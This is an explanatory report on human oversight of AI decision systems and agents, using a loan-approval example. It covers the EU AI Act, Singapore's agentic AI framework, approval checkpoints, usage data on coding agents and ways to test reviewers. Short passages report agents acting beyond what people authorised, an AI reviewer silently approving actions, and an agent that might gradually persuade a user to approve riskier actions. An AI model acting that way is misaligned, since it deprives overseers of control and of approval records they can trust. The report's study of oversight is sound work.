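1. The laws described here don't require an organisation to compare the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems and declare their accuracy. Those tests must also ensure that the system complies with Article 14, which a strict regulator could read as requiring a trial with human overseers. The Act doesn't say so explicitly, and the lender has no matching duty to test its own officers.

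2. The AI Act names automation bias but not algorithm aversion. Officers in Europe may therefore get training on trusting AI too much and none on rejecting good advice, although the professionals in the Commission's own experiment did plenty of the latter.

3. The law does best on skill and authority, which Article 26 makes compulsory. It leaves time to the vague word "support" and doesn't address incentives.

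4. Under Article 26 the lender has to monitor the AI while using it, but not the people who oversee the AI. The logs it must keep don't show whether an officer's decisions were right.

*AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, proposed using the law to close this gap. It gave examples of both successful and failed oversight, and reported an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm. If oversight works in some places and fails in others, an organisation can't tell whether its own oversight works just by following a general rule that a person must take part.

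### Approval before adoption

Green would ask for the evidence before a government agency uses an algorithm. The agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Green doesn't want to abolish human oversight or ban algorithms altogether.

The agency would first check whether society should forbid the use no matter how accurate the system is. Green's example is police use of facial recognition, where better oversight wouldn't solve the problem and might make an unjust system harder to oppose. For other uses, the choice depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in tests.

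| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides most or all cases | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also show that they can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. Green suggests running experiments first with members of the public, because these are quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who will use the system. The agency would keep monitoring those professionals, since their habits can change, as those of Kentucky's judges did.

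The public would then review the agency's report. Green models this step on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. Federal and state agencies could instead publish their plans, invite comments and respond to them.

The proposal can delay the use of a better system, because Green would leave decisions with people when the evidence is unclear and the two principles in the table conflict. If the lender's officer is right 60% of the time and the AI 80%, the lender makes 20 more wrong decisions per 100 applications while it waits for better evidence. Green could answer that the lender doesn't know these figures until it has run the tests, and that it can run them on old files within weeks. Public approval also doesn't guarantee quality, because a council can approve a bad system or reject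 a good one.

A private lender has no city council to ask, but it could voluntarily adopt the first half of the proposal. Before buying the AI, the lender's directors could require and sign a written report on how well its officers decide with and without the AI. If the AI later treated applicants unfairly, the directors would be on record as having approved its use, and they would find it harder to blame the officer who refused the application.

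## How do frameworks for AI agents change the human role?

Most of the frameworks so far assume that an AI gives advice and a person decides what to do with it. An AI agent also carries out the work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that submits receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, finds the amount and vendor, categorises the expense and enters it in the company's system. If the system rejects a hotel bill as too expensive, the agent may stop and ask whether it should look up the expense policy.

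Suppose the lender replaces its AI with an agent that handles each application from start to finish. The agent asks for missing documents, reads the payslips, fetches a credit record, checks the employer, works out an affordable repayment, updates the customer database, decides, writes to the applicant, prepares the contract and pays out the loan. The loan officer, who used to make one decision per file, could now check up to ten steps, and the letter and the payment are hard to undo. An applicant who is wrongly refused may have gone to another lender by the time anyone notices.

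Mistakes also carry over into later steps. If the agent misreads a payslip at the second step, it can do everything afterwards correctly and still reach the wrong result. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it completes only about 90% of ten-step files without an error.

### Five hundred requests a day

Having the officer approve every step is one safeguard, but it could take more time than she has. If the lender receives 50 applications a day, with ten steps each, she would get 500 approval requests. At two minutes each, they would take nearly 17 hours. To finish in an eight-hour day, she would have to handle each request in less than a minute.

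In Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, a journalist describes testing Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. The agent asked for permission before taking potentially harmful actions, but the journalist often didn't understand what a proposed action would do or why it was needed. Repeatedly approving commands soon became annoying, so the journalist gave the agent blanket permission for many common ones. This is only one person's experience, but a loan officer with 500 requests to review would have the same reason to give blanket approval.

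The lender could employ three officers to share the 17 hours, but they would have little time for anything else, and the agent might not save any money. The lender needs to decide which steps a person should check and how to protect itself from mistakes in the others.

### Singapore's limits on what an agent can reach

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), offers official guidance on both. The guidance is for organisations that build their own agents or buy them, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the announcement of the first version in January by the digital ministry, MDDI. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

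IMDA acknowledges that "continuous human oversight over all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale", so its framework starts with ways to limit the damage an agent can do when no one is monitoring it.

An organisation should first consider whether the task suits an agent. The risk is greater if mistakes would be serious or hard to reverse, if the agent can change data as well as read it, or if it has a lot of freedom in how it works. The organisation should then give the agent only the tools and data it needs, make it follow a set procedure where possible, and have a way to take it offline. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. People generally shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

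IMDA prefers limits enforced by a computer system over instructions in the agent's prompt, which the agent may forget or get around. The lender could tell its agent never to pay out more than $5,000, or it could set its payment system to reject larger payments from the agent. The payment system's limit works even if the agent makes a mistake and the officer is too tired to notice. But it can't stop a bad loan of $4,000 or an unfair refusal, because the agent is allowed to take every step that leads to them.

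One of IMDA's case studies is close to the lender's business. Bank of Singapore, part of the banking group OCBC, uses agents to read clients' tax submissions, property documents and similar papers, and to draft a memo on where their wealth came from. The agents can't start work by themselves or make decisions, and people validate the final memo. The AI therefore only advises and can't take an irreversible action. The bank still depends on its reviewers to notice mistakes in a well-written draft.

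### From operator to observer

IMDA describes four levels of human involvement and refers readers to *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines five levels by the role the user plays. The two scales roughly correspond.

| User's role in the five-level scale | Closest level in Singapore's framework | What the officer does |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Agent proposes, human operates | Plans the work and approves each action |
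| Collaborator | Agent and human collaborate | Shares the work, approves significant steps and can take over |
| Consultant | None | Gives feedback when the agent asks for it, but can't take over |
| Approver | Agent operates, human approves | Deals only with critical steps and problems the agent can't solve |
| Observer | Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing |

The term "observer" overstates the person's control. On the five-level scale, an observer can read the agent's logs and use an emergency off-switch, but can't otherwise change what it does. At IMDA's equivalent level, someone may audit the agent's actions afterwards. A human on the loop, by contrast, watches the agent and can step in. A lender could therefore call its officers observers even if nobody was watching when the agent refused an applicant.

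Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a simple one run alone on a narrow task. Unlike the Forvis Mazars maturity model, they don't treat more autonomy as progress in itself. They also accept that people can make the result worse by intervening, for example when the information is too complex to follow. That fits the finding that people often reduce the accuracy of a stronger AI.

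The same product can operate at several levels. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which applies the five-level scale to products on the market, places Claude Code at levels one to four. In one mode it behaves much like a chatbot, and in another it takes many steps without approval. A company that wants to know how closely its staff supervise an agent therefore has to find out which settings they use.

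### Where to put the checkpoints

A checkpoint is a point in the work where the agent must wait for a person's approval. IMDA suggests checkpoints for four kinds of action:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in a high-risk field
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data, sending communications or making payments
- unusual actions, such as opening a database that has nothing to do with the task
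- actions that users have asked to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount

The lender could have its officer approve each decision before the agent writes to the applicant or pays out money. It could also make the agent wait for approval whenever it did something unusual, such as looking up a customer who hadn't applied for a loan. With 50 applications and 10 unusual actions a day, the officer would get 60 requests and have eight minutes for each.

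This won't necessarily catch more mistakes. Suppose the agent makes 10 harmful mistakes a day. If the officer rushes through all 500 requests, she notices 20% of them, or 2. With eight minutes per request, she notices 60% of the mistakes that are visible at her checkpoints. If 6 of the 10 are visible there, she catches 3.6 a day on average. If only 3 are visible there, she catches 1.8, fewer than if she rushed through everything.

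The checkpoints help if the reviewer catches a larger share of the agent's mistakes at them than she would by checking every step. The share she catches at checkpoints is the fraction of mistakes visible there multiplied by the fraction of those she notices. The lender can raise the first fraction by showing her more than the final action. A request to pay out $4,000 looks normal even if the agent misread the payslip eight steps earlier, so she needs to see the payslip too.

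IMDA also says that an approval request should be short and make the risk clear, instead of showing the reviewer long logs. For complicated work, it may be more productive to let the reviewer edit the agent's plan before the agent starts. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require the reviewer to give a written reason before approving or rejecting. Both decisions should require a reason, because a busy reviewer would find it easier to approve if only rejections needed one.

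Short requests have a drawback, since whoever writes the summary decides what to leave out. If the agent writes it, the officer may never see the fact that would have changed her mind. IMDA itself warns that an agent's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. The officer should at least be able to open the original documents from the request.

In another of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, an automation company, sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether it could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, and someone audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the solution. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. By considering in advance whether review is realistic, Dayos avoids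 relying on reviews that nobody has time to do. But its tiers don't show whether engineers make fewer mistakes than the agent on the harder requests, and sorting loans by their stakes has the same weakness.

### Tencent's coding agent

IMDA's most detailed example of checkpoints is CodeBuddy, an agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent that plans, writes, tests and deploys software. CodeBuddy's default permissions depend on the type of action.

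| Action | Approval |
|---|---|
| Reading files | Not needed |
| Changing files | Needed, and lasts for the session |
| Running commands | Needed, and permanent for that project or command |
| Fetching something from the web | Needed |
| Using outside tools | Depends on rules to allow, ask or deny, with an extra check for new connections |

Users and organisations can change the defaults for each project. They might let the agent edit an internal documentation site freely but set stricter rules for a project with access to passwords or customer data. CodeBuddy explains the complex commands it proposes in plain language, for instance that a command will back up a database without changing it. It can ask for approval again if a previously approved command later appears in a suspicious form.

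Tencent reduces the number of approval requests mainly by letting one approval cover many actions. This is a sensible way to avoid tiring people out, but an engineer who permanently approves a command also approves future uses that she can't foresee. She then depends on the software to detect suspicious uses. The case study contains no figures on how many harmful commands engineers or the software stopped.

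The method would also be riskier for the lender than for programmers, who can usually restore earlier versions of their code. If an officer gave the agent permanent permission to send standard letters, it could send a refusal to someone who should have got a loan.

Another way to reduce requests is to use a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where an agent can run some commands without constantly asking for permission. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, lets developers run coding agents this way, which works well for trying things out. The lender could let its agent draft decisions in a sandbox, but it would still have to decide who checks them before they reach applicants.

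### Checking the approvers

IMDA tells organisations to audit the people who approve an agent's actions. Organisations can track how often reviewers override the agent, since a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, and how quickly they respond, since very quick approvals may come from tired or overly trusting reviewers. They can also look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's.

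Reviewers need expertise in the work they review. IMDA gives the example of a person who creates software by describing it to an agent and can't judge whether the code is robust. Organisations should teach reviewers how agents typically fail and make sure reviewers keep their core skills. IMDA worries that agents will take over the simple tasks on which new staff used to learn, much as Bainbridge worried about the operators of automated plants.

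Automated monitoring is supposed to catch what people miss. A system can raise an alarm after several failed attempts to use a tool, detect unusual patterns, or use one agent to watch another. If no approver is available, or if the agent tries something no rule covers, IMDA recommends denying the action by default. Nobody could then treat the loan officer's silence as consent. If the officer had gone home, the lender's agent would have to wait until morning to pay out a loan, which would annoy some customers.

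An approval may also come from an AI. *How Agents Ask for Permission* examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026.

With Claude set to "Needs approval", the researchers found that an AI reviewer sometimes approved actions, such as creating an email draft, without telling the user. A draft email is harmless enough, but if the lender wants to use its approval records as evidence of human oversight, it has to know which approvals came from a human.

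### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has some of the best data on how closely users supervise agents when they can choose. Anthropic studied its own product and benefits commercially if people trust agents with more work, so its interpretation deserves some caution.

By default, Claude Code users have to approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or until the user stops it.

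Most agent turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Users who turn on automatic approval have to decide when to check on the agent.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built, and estimated that a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Claude classified the actions and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, whereas in the lender's ten-step process, the letter and the payment alone would make irreversible actions up to 20% of the total.

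### More code than people can review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens to the colleagues who check an agent's work. It followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product.

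The company reached its goal in April 2026, and by then AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to review, and the typical pull request was also longer.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
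| With a human review | 89% | 68% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a human without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

People reviewed a smaller share of pull requests than before, but more of them in total. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards. People reviewed roughly 211 of those, compared with 89 before, and about 99 got no human review, compared with 11 before.

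Code quality didn't obviously suffer. Developers didn't have to reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. According to He and colleagues, this is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures miss many defects and later maintenance problems. The AI reviewers may have caught problems that people no longer looked for, or any damage may take longer to appear.

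This was one unusually enthusiastic company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds more mixed results. People reviewed a smaller share of AI-written changes than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very active contributors may explain it. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds of changes, including those with no detectable use of AI.

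Human code reviewers now give some of their attention to AI reviewers. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers reported checking whether an AI's review comments were valid. The study's interviews suggest that teams may adopt AI review because they have more code to check, though its data can't prove this.

### Better-targeted supervision or less scrutiny?

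Anthropic thinks that users change how they supervise agents as they gain experience, rather than supervising less. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People should need to correct an agent less often if it has become more reliable.

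The same figures could describe people who have stopped paying attention. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns alone. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with catching mistakes. In about 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, while in others Claude was slow or the user already had enough help. If the 32% share also holds for experienced users, they corrected or informed the agent in only about 3% of turns. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

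Independent data partly support Anthropic's view. *SWE-chat* (2026) found that users interrupted Claude Code in only 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, but objected to its response after roughly 46% of prompts. So much of their supervision happens after the agent has stopped, and interruption counts don't include it. The study also found that Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, much less often than Anthropic had reported. This low rate is a reason not to rely on the agent to ask for help.

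Users can object to an agent's code after it's written, because they can test it and have the agent change it before anyone relies on it, but an objection comes too late once an applicant has received a refusal. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise, and that the shift away from approvals may be slower in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

Both interpretations can be right, but about different people. Claude Code's users set the task, know what they want and will probably notice if they don't get it. The reviewers in He's study receive a growing queue of other people's work. The lender's officer is more like those reviewers, since applications arrive whether or not she has time for them. If the agent lets the lender process three times as many applications, she will probably approve more of them without comment.

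Anthropic uses its findings to argue against requiring a person to approve every action, which it says would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The 500 requests a day support that argument. But Anthropic hasn't shown that people who monitor agents catch the serious mistakes, because neither automatic approvals nor interruptions show how many they miss.

### When the agent doesn't ask

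In 2026, some AI agents acted beyond what people had authorised. An approval process alone can't prevent this, because a person can reject an action only if the agent, or the system around it, submits that action to her. A lender using agents, for example, would also need limits that the agent can't change, monitoring that doesn't depend on the agent's own reports, and a quick way to shut the agent down.

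An agent could also misuse the approval process. Feng, McDonald and Zhang raise the possibility that an agent with goals of its own could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. They leave open how to detect this. In Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*,

 the argument is likewise that agents need more than a human in the loop. The two researchers describe three ways to oversee an agent: auditing its work afterwards, monitoring it in real time and steering it as it goes.

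IMDA recommends testing the controls before deployment, for example by having the agent attempt forbidden actions, and checking that the agent asks for approval when it should. The lender should do both, but neither test would show whether the officer makes the right decision when asked.

### How agent guidance answers the four questions

IMDA wants organisations to test whether an agent completes whole tasks accurately, which would show the lender how well the AI does alone. It doesn't ask them to compare this with how well the officer does alone or how well the two do together. Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose something closer to this comparison, an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks by itself, and a person then gets more involved in each round until the agent reaches a target score. This would show the lender how little help the agent needs, but not whether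 more help would make the results worse, because the test stops at the target score.

When IMDA discusses reliance, it focuses on automation bias and alert fatigue and pays much less attention to people who reject an agent's good work. Its audits could still reveal both problems, because an officer who overrules the agent far more often than her colleagues would stand out as much as one who never overrules it.

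IMDA covers skill well by asking for both expertise in the task and training on the agent. It gives people authority through checkpoints and the power to pause the agent or take over its work. It also does more than most frameworks to protect their time, because tighter limits and fewer checkpoints leave fewer requests to review. But it doesn't tell organisations to work out how many requests one person can handle. The US bank regulator's framework, which also covers agents, is clearer that a reviewer must have the capacity to do the job.

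IMDA answers the fourth question better than the playbooks, standards and laws, because it explicitly tells organisations to check whether human oversight remains effective. But the measures it suggests, override rates and response times, are only indirect, because they don't show how many of the agent's mistakes an officer has let through.

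## How can an organisation test whether its oversight works?

An organisation can go beyond IMDA's indirect measures by counting how many of an AI's mistakes its reviewers correct and how many correct outputs they spoil. It can't look these figures up, because, as Johann Laux pointed out in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, there is no general assessment of how reliable human overseers are. The lender therefore has to test its own officers, in five steps:

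1. State what the officers' review is for and what result would count as success.
2. Measure how well the officers, the AI and the two together decide the same cases.
3. Use the results to choose between automating the decision, having the AI assist, splitting the cases and doing without the AI.
4. Once the system is in use, insert known errors and count how many the officers catch.
5. Test again when the model, the staff or the workload changes.

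### Deciding what the review is for

Gaube and colleagues separate a task from its oversight. At the lender, the task layer contains the lending decision, the AI, the officers who use it and the rules they work under. The oversight layer contains the people who watch that work for risks, along with their tools, time and authority. One person can work in both layers. An officer does the task when she decides whether an applicant can afford a loan, and oversees it when she reports that the AI keeps misreading payslips from one employer.

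A lender that doesn't explain the difference between the two jobs may get neither done well. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes a trade-off, familiar from older automation, between trusting the machine too much and doing everything oneself. An officer who works through every application from scratch may decide well, but the lender gains little from the AI.

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop in which people monitor the task, assess the risk, decide what to do, intervene, and then monitor the effect. They list three preconditions for monitoring and two for intervention, building on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024).

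| Precondition | A question for the lender |
|---|---|
| The information is available | Can the officer open the bank statements the AI used? |
| She notices it | Does her screen show that the payslip and the bank statement disagree? |
| She interprets it correctly | Does she know that the AI is weak on self-employed applicants? |
| She is able to act | Does she have the authority, skill and willingness to overrule the AI? |
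| The intervention is feasible | Can she correct the decision before the letter goes out? |

These questions are most useful after a test has shown that the lender's officers miss errors and the lender wants to know why. If officers miss errors because they can't open the bank statements, for example, more training won't help.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, they noticed that two people shared formal responsibility for oversight, so each might leave it to the other. Filling in the template can expose a flaw in oversight, but nobody has yet shown that organisations that use it do less harm.

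The framework also includes three increasingly demanding goals for oversight: officers could take over when the AI fails, detect and correct its errors, or make better decisions with it than either would alone. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) suggests two possible criteria for success: people with the AI do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than people without it. These criteria can conflict. In the earlier example, the officer was right 60% of the time alone and 77% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 80% of the time, so her review meets the second criterion but not the first.

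Langer, Lazar and Baum warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that an organisation can justify almost any oversight arrangement in hindsight as the "best possible" option. Its directors should therefore choose a criterion before they see any results.

### Catches, misses and false alarms

When an officer reviews a yes-or-no recommendation, there are four possible outcomes. She can override a wrong recommendation (a catch) or accept it (a miss). She can also override a correct one (a false alarm) or accept it (a correct acceptance).

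Suppose the AI makes 10,000 recommendations and gets 500 of them wrong. Two reviewers each check all 10,000 and override 500.

| | First reviewer | Second reviewer | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches | 400 | 50 | 0 |
| Misses | 100 | 450 | 500 |
| False alarms | 100 | 450 | 0 |
| Correct acceptances | 9,400 | 9,050 | 9,500 |
| **Wrong decisions left** | **200** | **900** | **500** |

The first reviewer removes more than half of the AI's mistakes, while the second nearly doubles them. A manager who looked only at override rates might think both were doing well, because both rates are 5%, the same as the AI's error rate. The second reviewer is barely better than chance, since someone who overrode 500 recommendations at random would catch about 25 errors.

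Review reduces the number of mistakes only if the reviewer overrides more wrong recommendations than right ones. This is the condition for synergy, applied to overrides. Here, right recommendations are 19 times as common as wrong ones, so a reviewer has to be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. The first reviewer is 76 times as likely, and the second is only about twice as likely.

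Psychologists analyse such results with signal detection theory, which separates two abilities that a simple accuracy score mixes together, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains. Strictly, only one of them is an ability. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell wrong recommendations from right ones. The criterion is how much evidence of a problem she needs before she overrides. The usual formulas are:

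- sensitivity: **d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)**
- criterion: **c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]**

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer can't tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones, and a lower c means she overrides more readily. The first reviewer catches 80% of errors and raises false alarms on about 1% of correct recommendations, which gives a d′ of about 3.1. The second has a d′ of about 0.4.

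The distinction helps the lender judge whether training has worked. Suppose an officer catches 50% of errors and overrides 7% of correct recommendations. After a warning that the AI makes mistakes, she catches 69% of errors and overrides 16% of correct recommendations. Her d′ is still about 1.5, so she has become more suspicious but no better at telling errors from correct recommendations. If the AI is 95% accurate, she now catches about 35 errors per 1,000 applications instead of 25, but she also overrides about 152 correct recommendations instead of 67.

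In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply signal detection theory to the oversight of inaccurate and unfair outputs. The theory has long been used in research on perception and memory, but they mainly argue for using it to study oversight. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses the theory's two measures, sensitivity and response bias, to test whether a longer account of an agent's work makes an overseer worse at finding errors or just more inclined to reject the work. The overseers in that experiment were language models, so the result may be different for people.

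The lender should report the four counts as well as d′, because the formulas assume that the evidence follows a bell curve and become unreliable when there are few errors. The counts also let the lender weigh each kind of mistake by the harm it does. According to *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, a false alarm in a pharmacy may cause only a minor disruption, while a miss could give a patient the wrong pill. In lending, a false alarm can be as harmful as a miss, because overriding a correct approval turns away a good customer.

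Some errors are also a matter of degree. The AI might recommend a loan of $6,000 to someone who can afford $5,000. *Fuzzy signal detection theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) lets one case count partly as a catch and partly as a miss. If the lender rates an error at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the officer's correction at 0.4, the case counts as 0.4 of a catch, 0.2 of a miss and 0.4 of a correct acceptance. Partial scoring is more realistic, but somebody has to choose the scale, so a lender would do better to begin with clear errors.

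### Testing all three on the same files

For the second step, the lender could take 400 old applications with known outcomes. The supplier must not have used these files to train the AI, or the AI will look better than it is. Half of the officers decide files 1 to 200 alone and files 201 to 400 with the AI, and the other half do the reverse. Every file then gets a decision made with the AI and one made without it, and no officer sees the same file twice. The lender can also run the AI alone on all 400 files, which takes no officer time.

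Schlicker's experiment shows that leaving out any of the three measurements can be misleading. The researchers had 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year medical students, classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. An AI gave recommendations, and the researchers lowered its accuracy from 90% in the first block of ten recordings to 60%, then 50%, then zero in the last block.

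| AI's accuracy | Physicians with the AI, compared with the AI alone | Compared with physicians alone |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Worse (81%) | – |
| 60% and 50% | Better | Worse |
| 0% | Better (58%) | Worse |

Half of the physicians classified each recording both before and after seeing the AI's answer. Their unaided accuracy stayed about the same throughout, but once the AI began to fail, its answers made the physicians less accurate than they were on their own. If the researchers had compared the physicians only with the AI, they might have concluded that oversight worked well during this period.

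In the last block, physicians who decided before seeing the AI's answer were right only 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw it straight away. In Buçinca's experiment with meals, by contrast, forcing people to think had helped when the AI was wrong. The AI always failed in the same order with the physicians, and the last block also had mismatched sound and pictures, so the result may not hold for other failures. A lender should test a forcing function, such as deciding first, on its own officers before relying on it.

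The lender also needs enough files. Suppose its 400 files repeat the earlier pattern, so that the officers correct the AI on 24 and wrongly overrule it on 36. Officers using the AI then score 77%, and the AI alone scores 80%. The 95% interval for that 3-point gap runs from almost 7 points worse than the AI to about 1 point better. The lender can be confident that the officers do better with the AI than without it, but not that they do worse than the AI alone. It would need about 1,300 files for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 3 points. Reading each file once with the AI and once without, at ten minutes a reading, would take more than 430 hours.

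Langer, Lazar and Baum recognise that tests like this need money and people who know how to run studies, which small firms may lack. A small lender could start with 400 files and accept that it can detect only large differences.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Old loans are an imperfect way to check whether lending decisions were right. A three-year loan takes up to three years to show whether the customer repays, and a sensible loan can still go bad if the customer falls ill. For faster results, the lender could count missed payments in the first six months, or have a panel of senior officers decide independently whether the AI misread any documents, much as the radiology researchers used a panel of specialists.

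Refused applicants are harder to test on, because the lender doesn't know whether they would have repaid. If it tests only on loans it made, it learns only how well its officers judge the kinds of applicant it used to accept. The lender could fill part of this gap, at some cost, by approving a few applicants it would normally refuse.

Another solution is for the organisation to decide at random, for each live case, whether the person sees the AI's recommendation (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*). The organisation can then work out how much the recommendations change the number of mistakes, even though it can't count all the mistakes in either group.

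Suppose the lender randomly assigns 1,000 applications to officers without the AI and 1,000 to officers with it. Let G be the number of applicants in each group who would repay a loan if they got one. The lender doesn't know G, but it should be about the same in both groups because the assignment was random.

| | Officer alone | Officer with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 540 | 570 |
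| Approved and defaulted | 60 | 50 |
| Refused but would have repaid | G − 540 | G − 570 |
| **All mistakes** | **G − 480** | **G − 520** |

When the lender subtracts one total from the other, G cancels out, leaving 40 fewer mistakes with the AI. The same subtraction works if the lender assigns different costs to wrong approvals and wrong refusals. The sample is too small to show whether the AI reduces mistakes, because the 95% interval runs from 93 fewer mistakes to 13 more.

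The method assumes that the recommendation affects the result only through the officer's decision. That might not hold if officers told some applicants that an AI had recommended refusing them, because those applicants might then behave differently. To avoid this, the lender could tell all applicants that it may use an AI, without revealing which files it used the AI on. The method also gives only a range for how well the AI would perform alone, because the AI would approve some people whom the officers refused, and nobody knows whether those people would have repaid.

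Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges saw a risk tool's recommendation in randomly selected cases. In 943 hearings where the judge did not see the recommendation, the decision differed from it about 30% of the time. In 948 hearings where the judge did see it, this fell to about 25%, but the judges' decisions were no more accurate. The tool alone tended to do worse than the judges, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble.

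By contrast, most judges in the bail study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. The two studies covered different courts and tools and used different methods, so both may be right. A court, like a lender, can't safely assume that results from elsewhere apply to it.

### Choosing an arrangement

| Most accurate arrangement in the test | Reasonable choice | What the lender still needs |
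|---|---|---|
| AI alone | Automate | Appeals, and regular checks on a sample of decisions |
| Officer with the AI | Have the AI assist | A limit on files per officer |
| Officer on some kinds of file, AI on others | Split the files | A second test of the split on new files |
| Officer alone | Don't use the AI | A new test if the supplier improves it |

The second test of a split matters because anyone who searches 400 files for a subset on which the officers do better will probably find one by chance. Agarwal and colleagues guarded against this in the fact-checking study by using new participants.

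The most accurate arrangement may not be the best choice, because the law may prevent the lender from automating, and one extra point of accuracy may not be worth twice the staff time. If the test can't separate two options, the lender could choose the one that is easier to reverse. A lender that has already paid for an AI has a reason to read an unclear result as a success, so it should take these steps before it signs a long contract, as Green would require of government agencies.

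### Inserting known errors

Officers may be more careful in a formal test than on a busy Friday. So once the system is in use, the lender should mix files with known errors into the officers' normal work.

Suppose an organisation inserts 60 errors over three months and the officers catch 45. Their catch rate is 75%, but with so few errors, the 95% interval runs from about 63% to 84%. If they catch 51 next time, they may not have improved. With 240 inserted errors and the same 75% catch rate, the interval would narrow to between about 69% and 80%.

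The results for one person are much less certain. An officer who catches 5 of 10 errors might have a true catch rate anywhere from 24% to 76%, so the lender shouldn't discipline her for that result. Even if the officers catch all 60 errors, they could still be missing up to about 6% of such errors, which may be too many if the error is lending to people using stolen identities.

Without inserted errors, an officer who reviews 40 files a day would take about 150 working days to see 60 errors if the AI is wrong on 1% of files, and someone would still have to find out which files they were. But inserting errors can also change the behaviour the lender is trying to measure, because people report problems more readily when problems are more common. Six officers at that pace review about 15,000 files in three months. If the AI is 95% accurate, those files contain about 750 real errors, so 60 inserted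 ones add little. If it is 99.9% accurate, they contain only about 15, so the insertions make errors about five times as common, and the officers will probably be more alert than usual.

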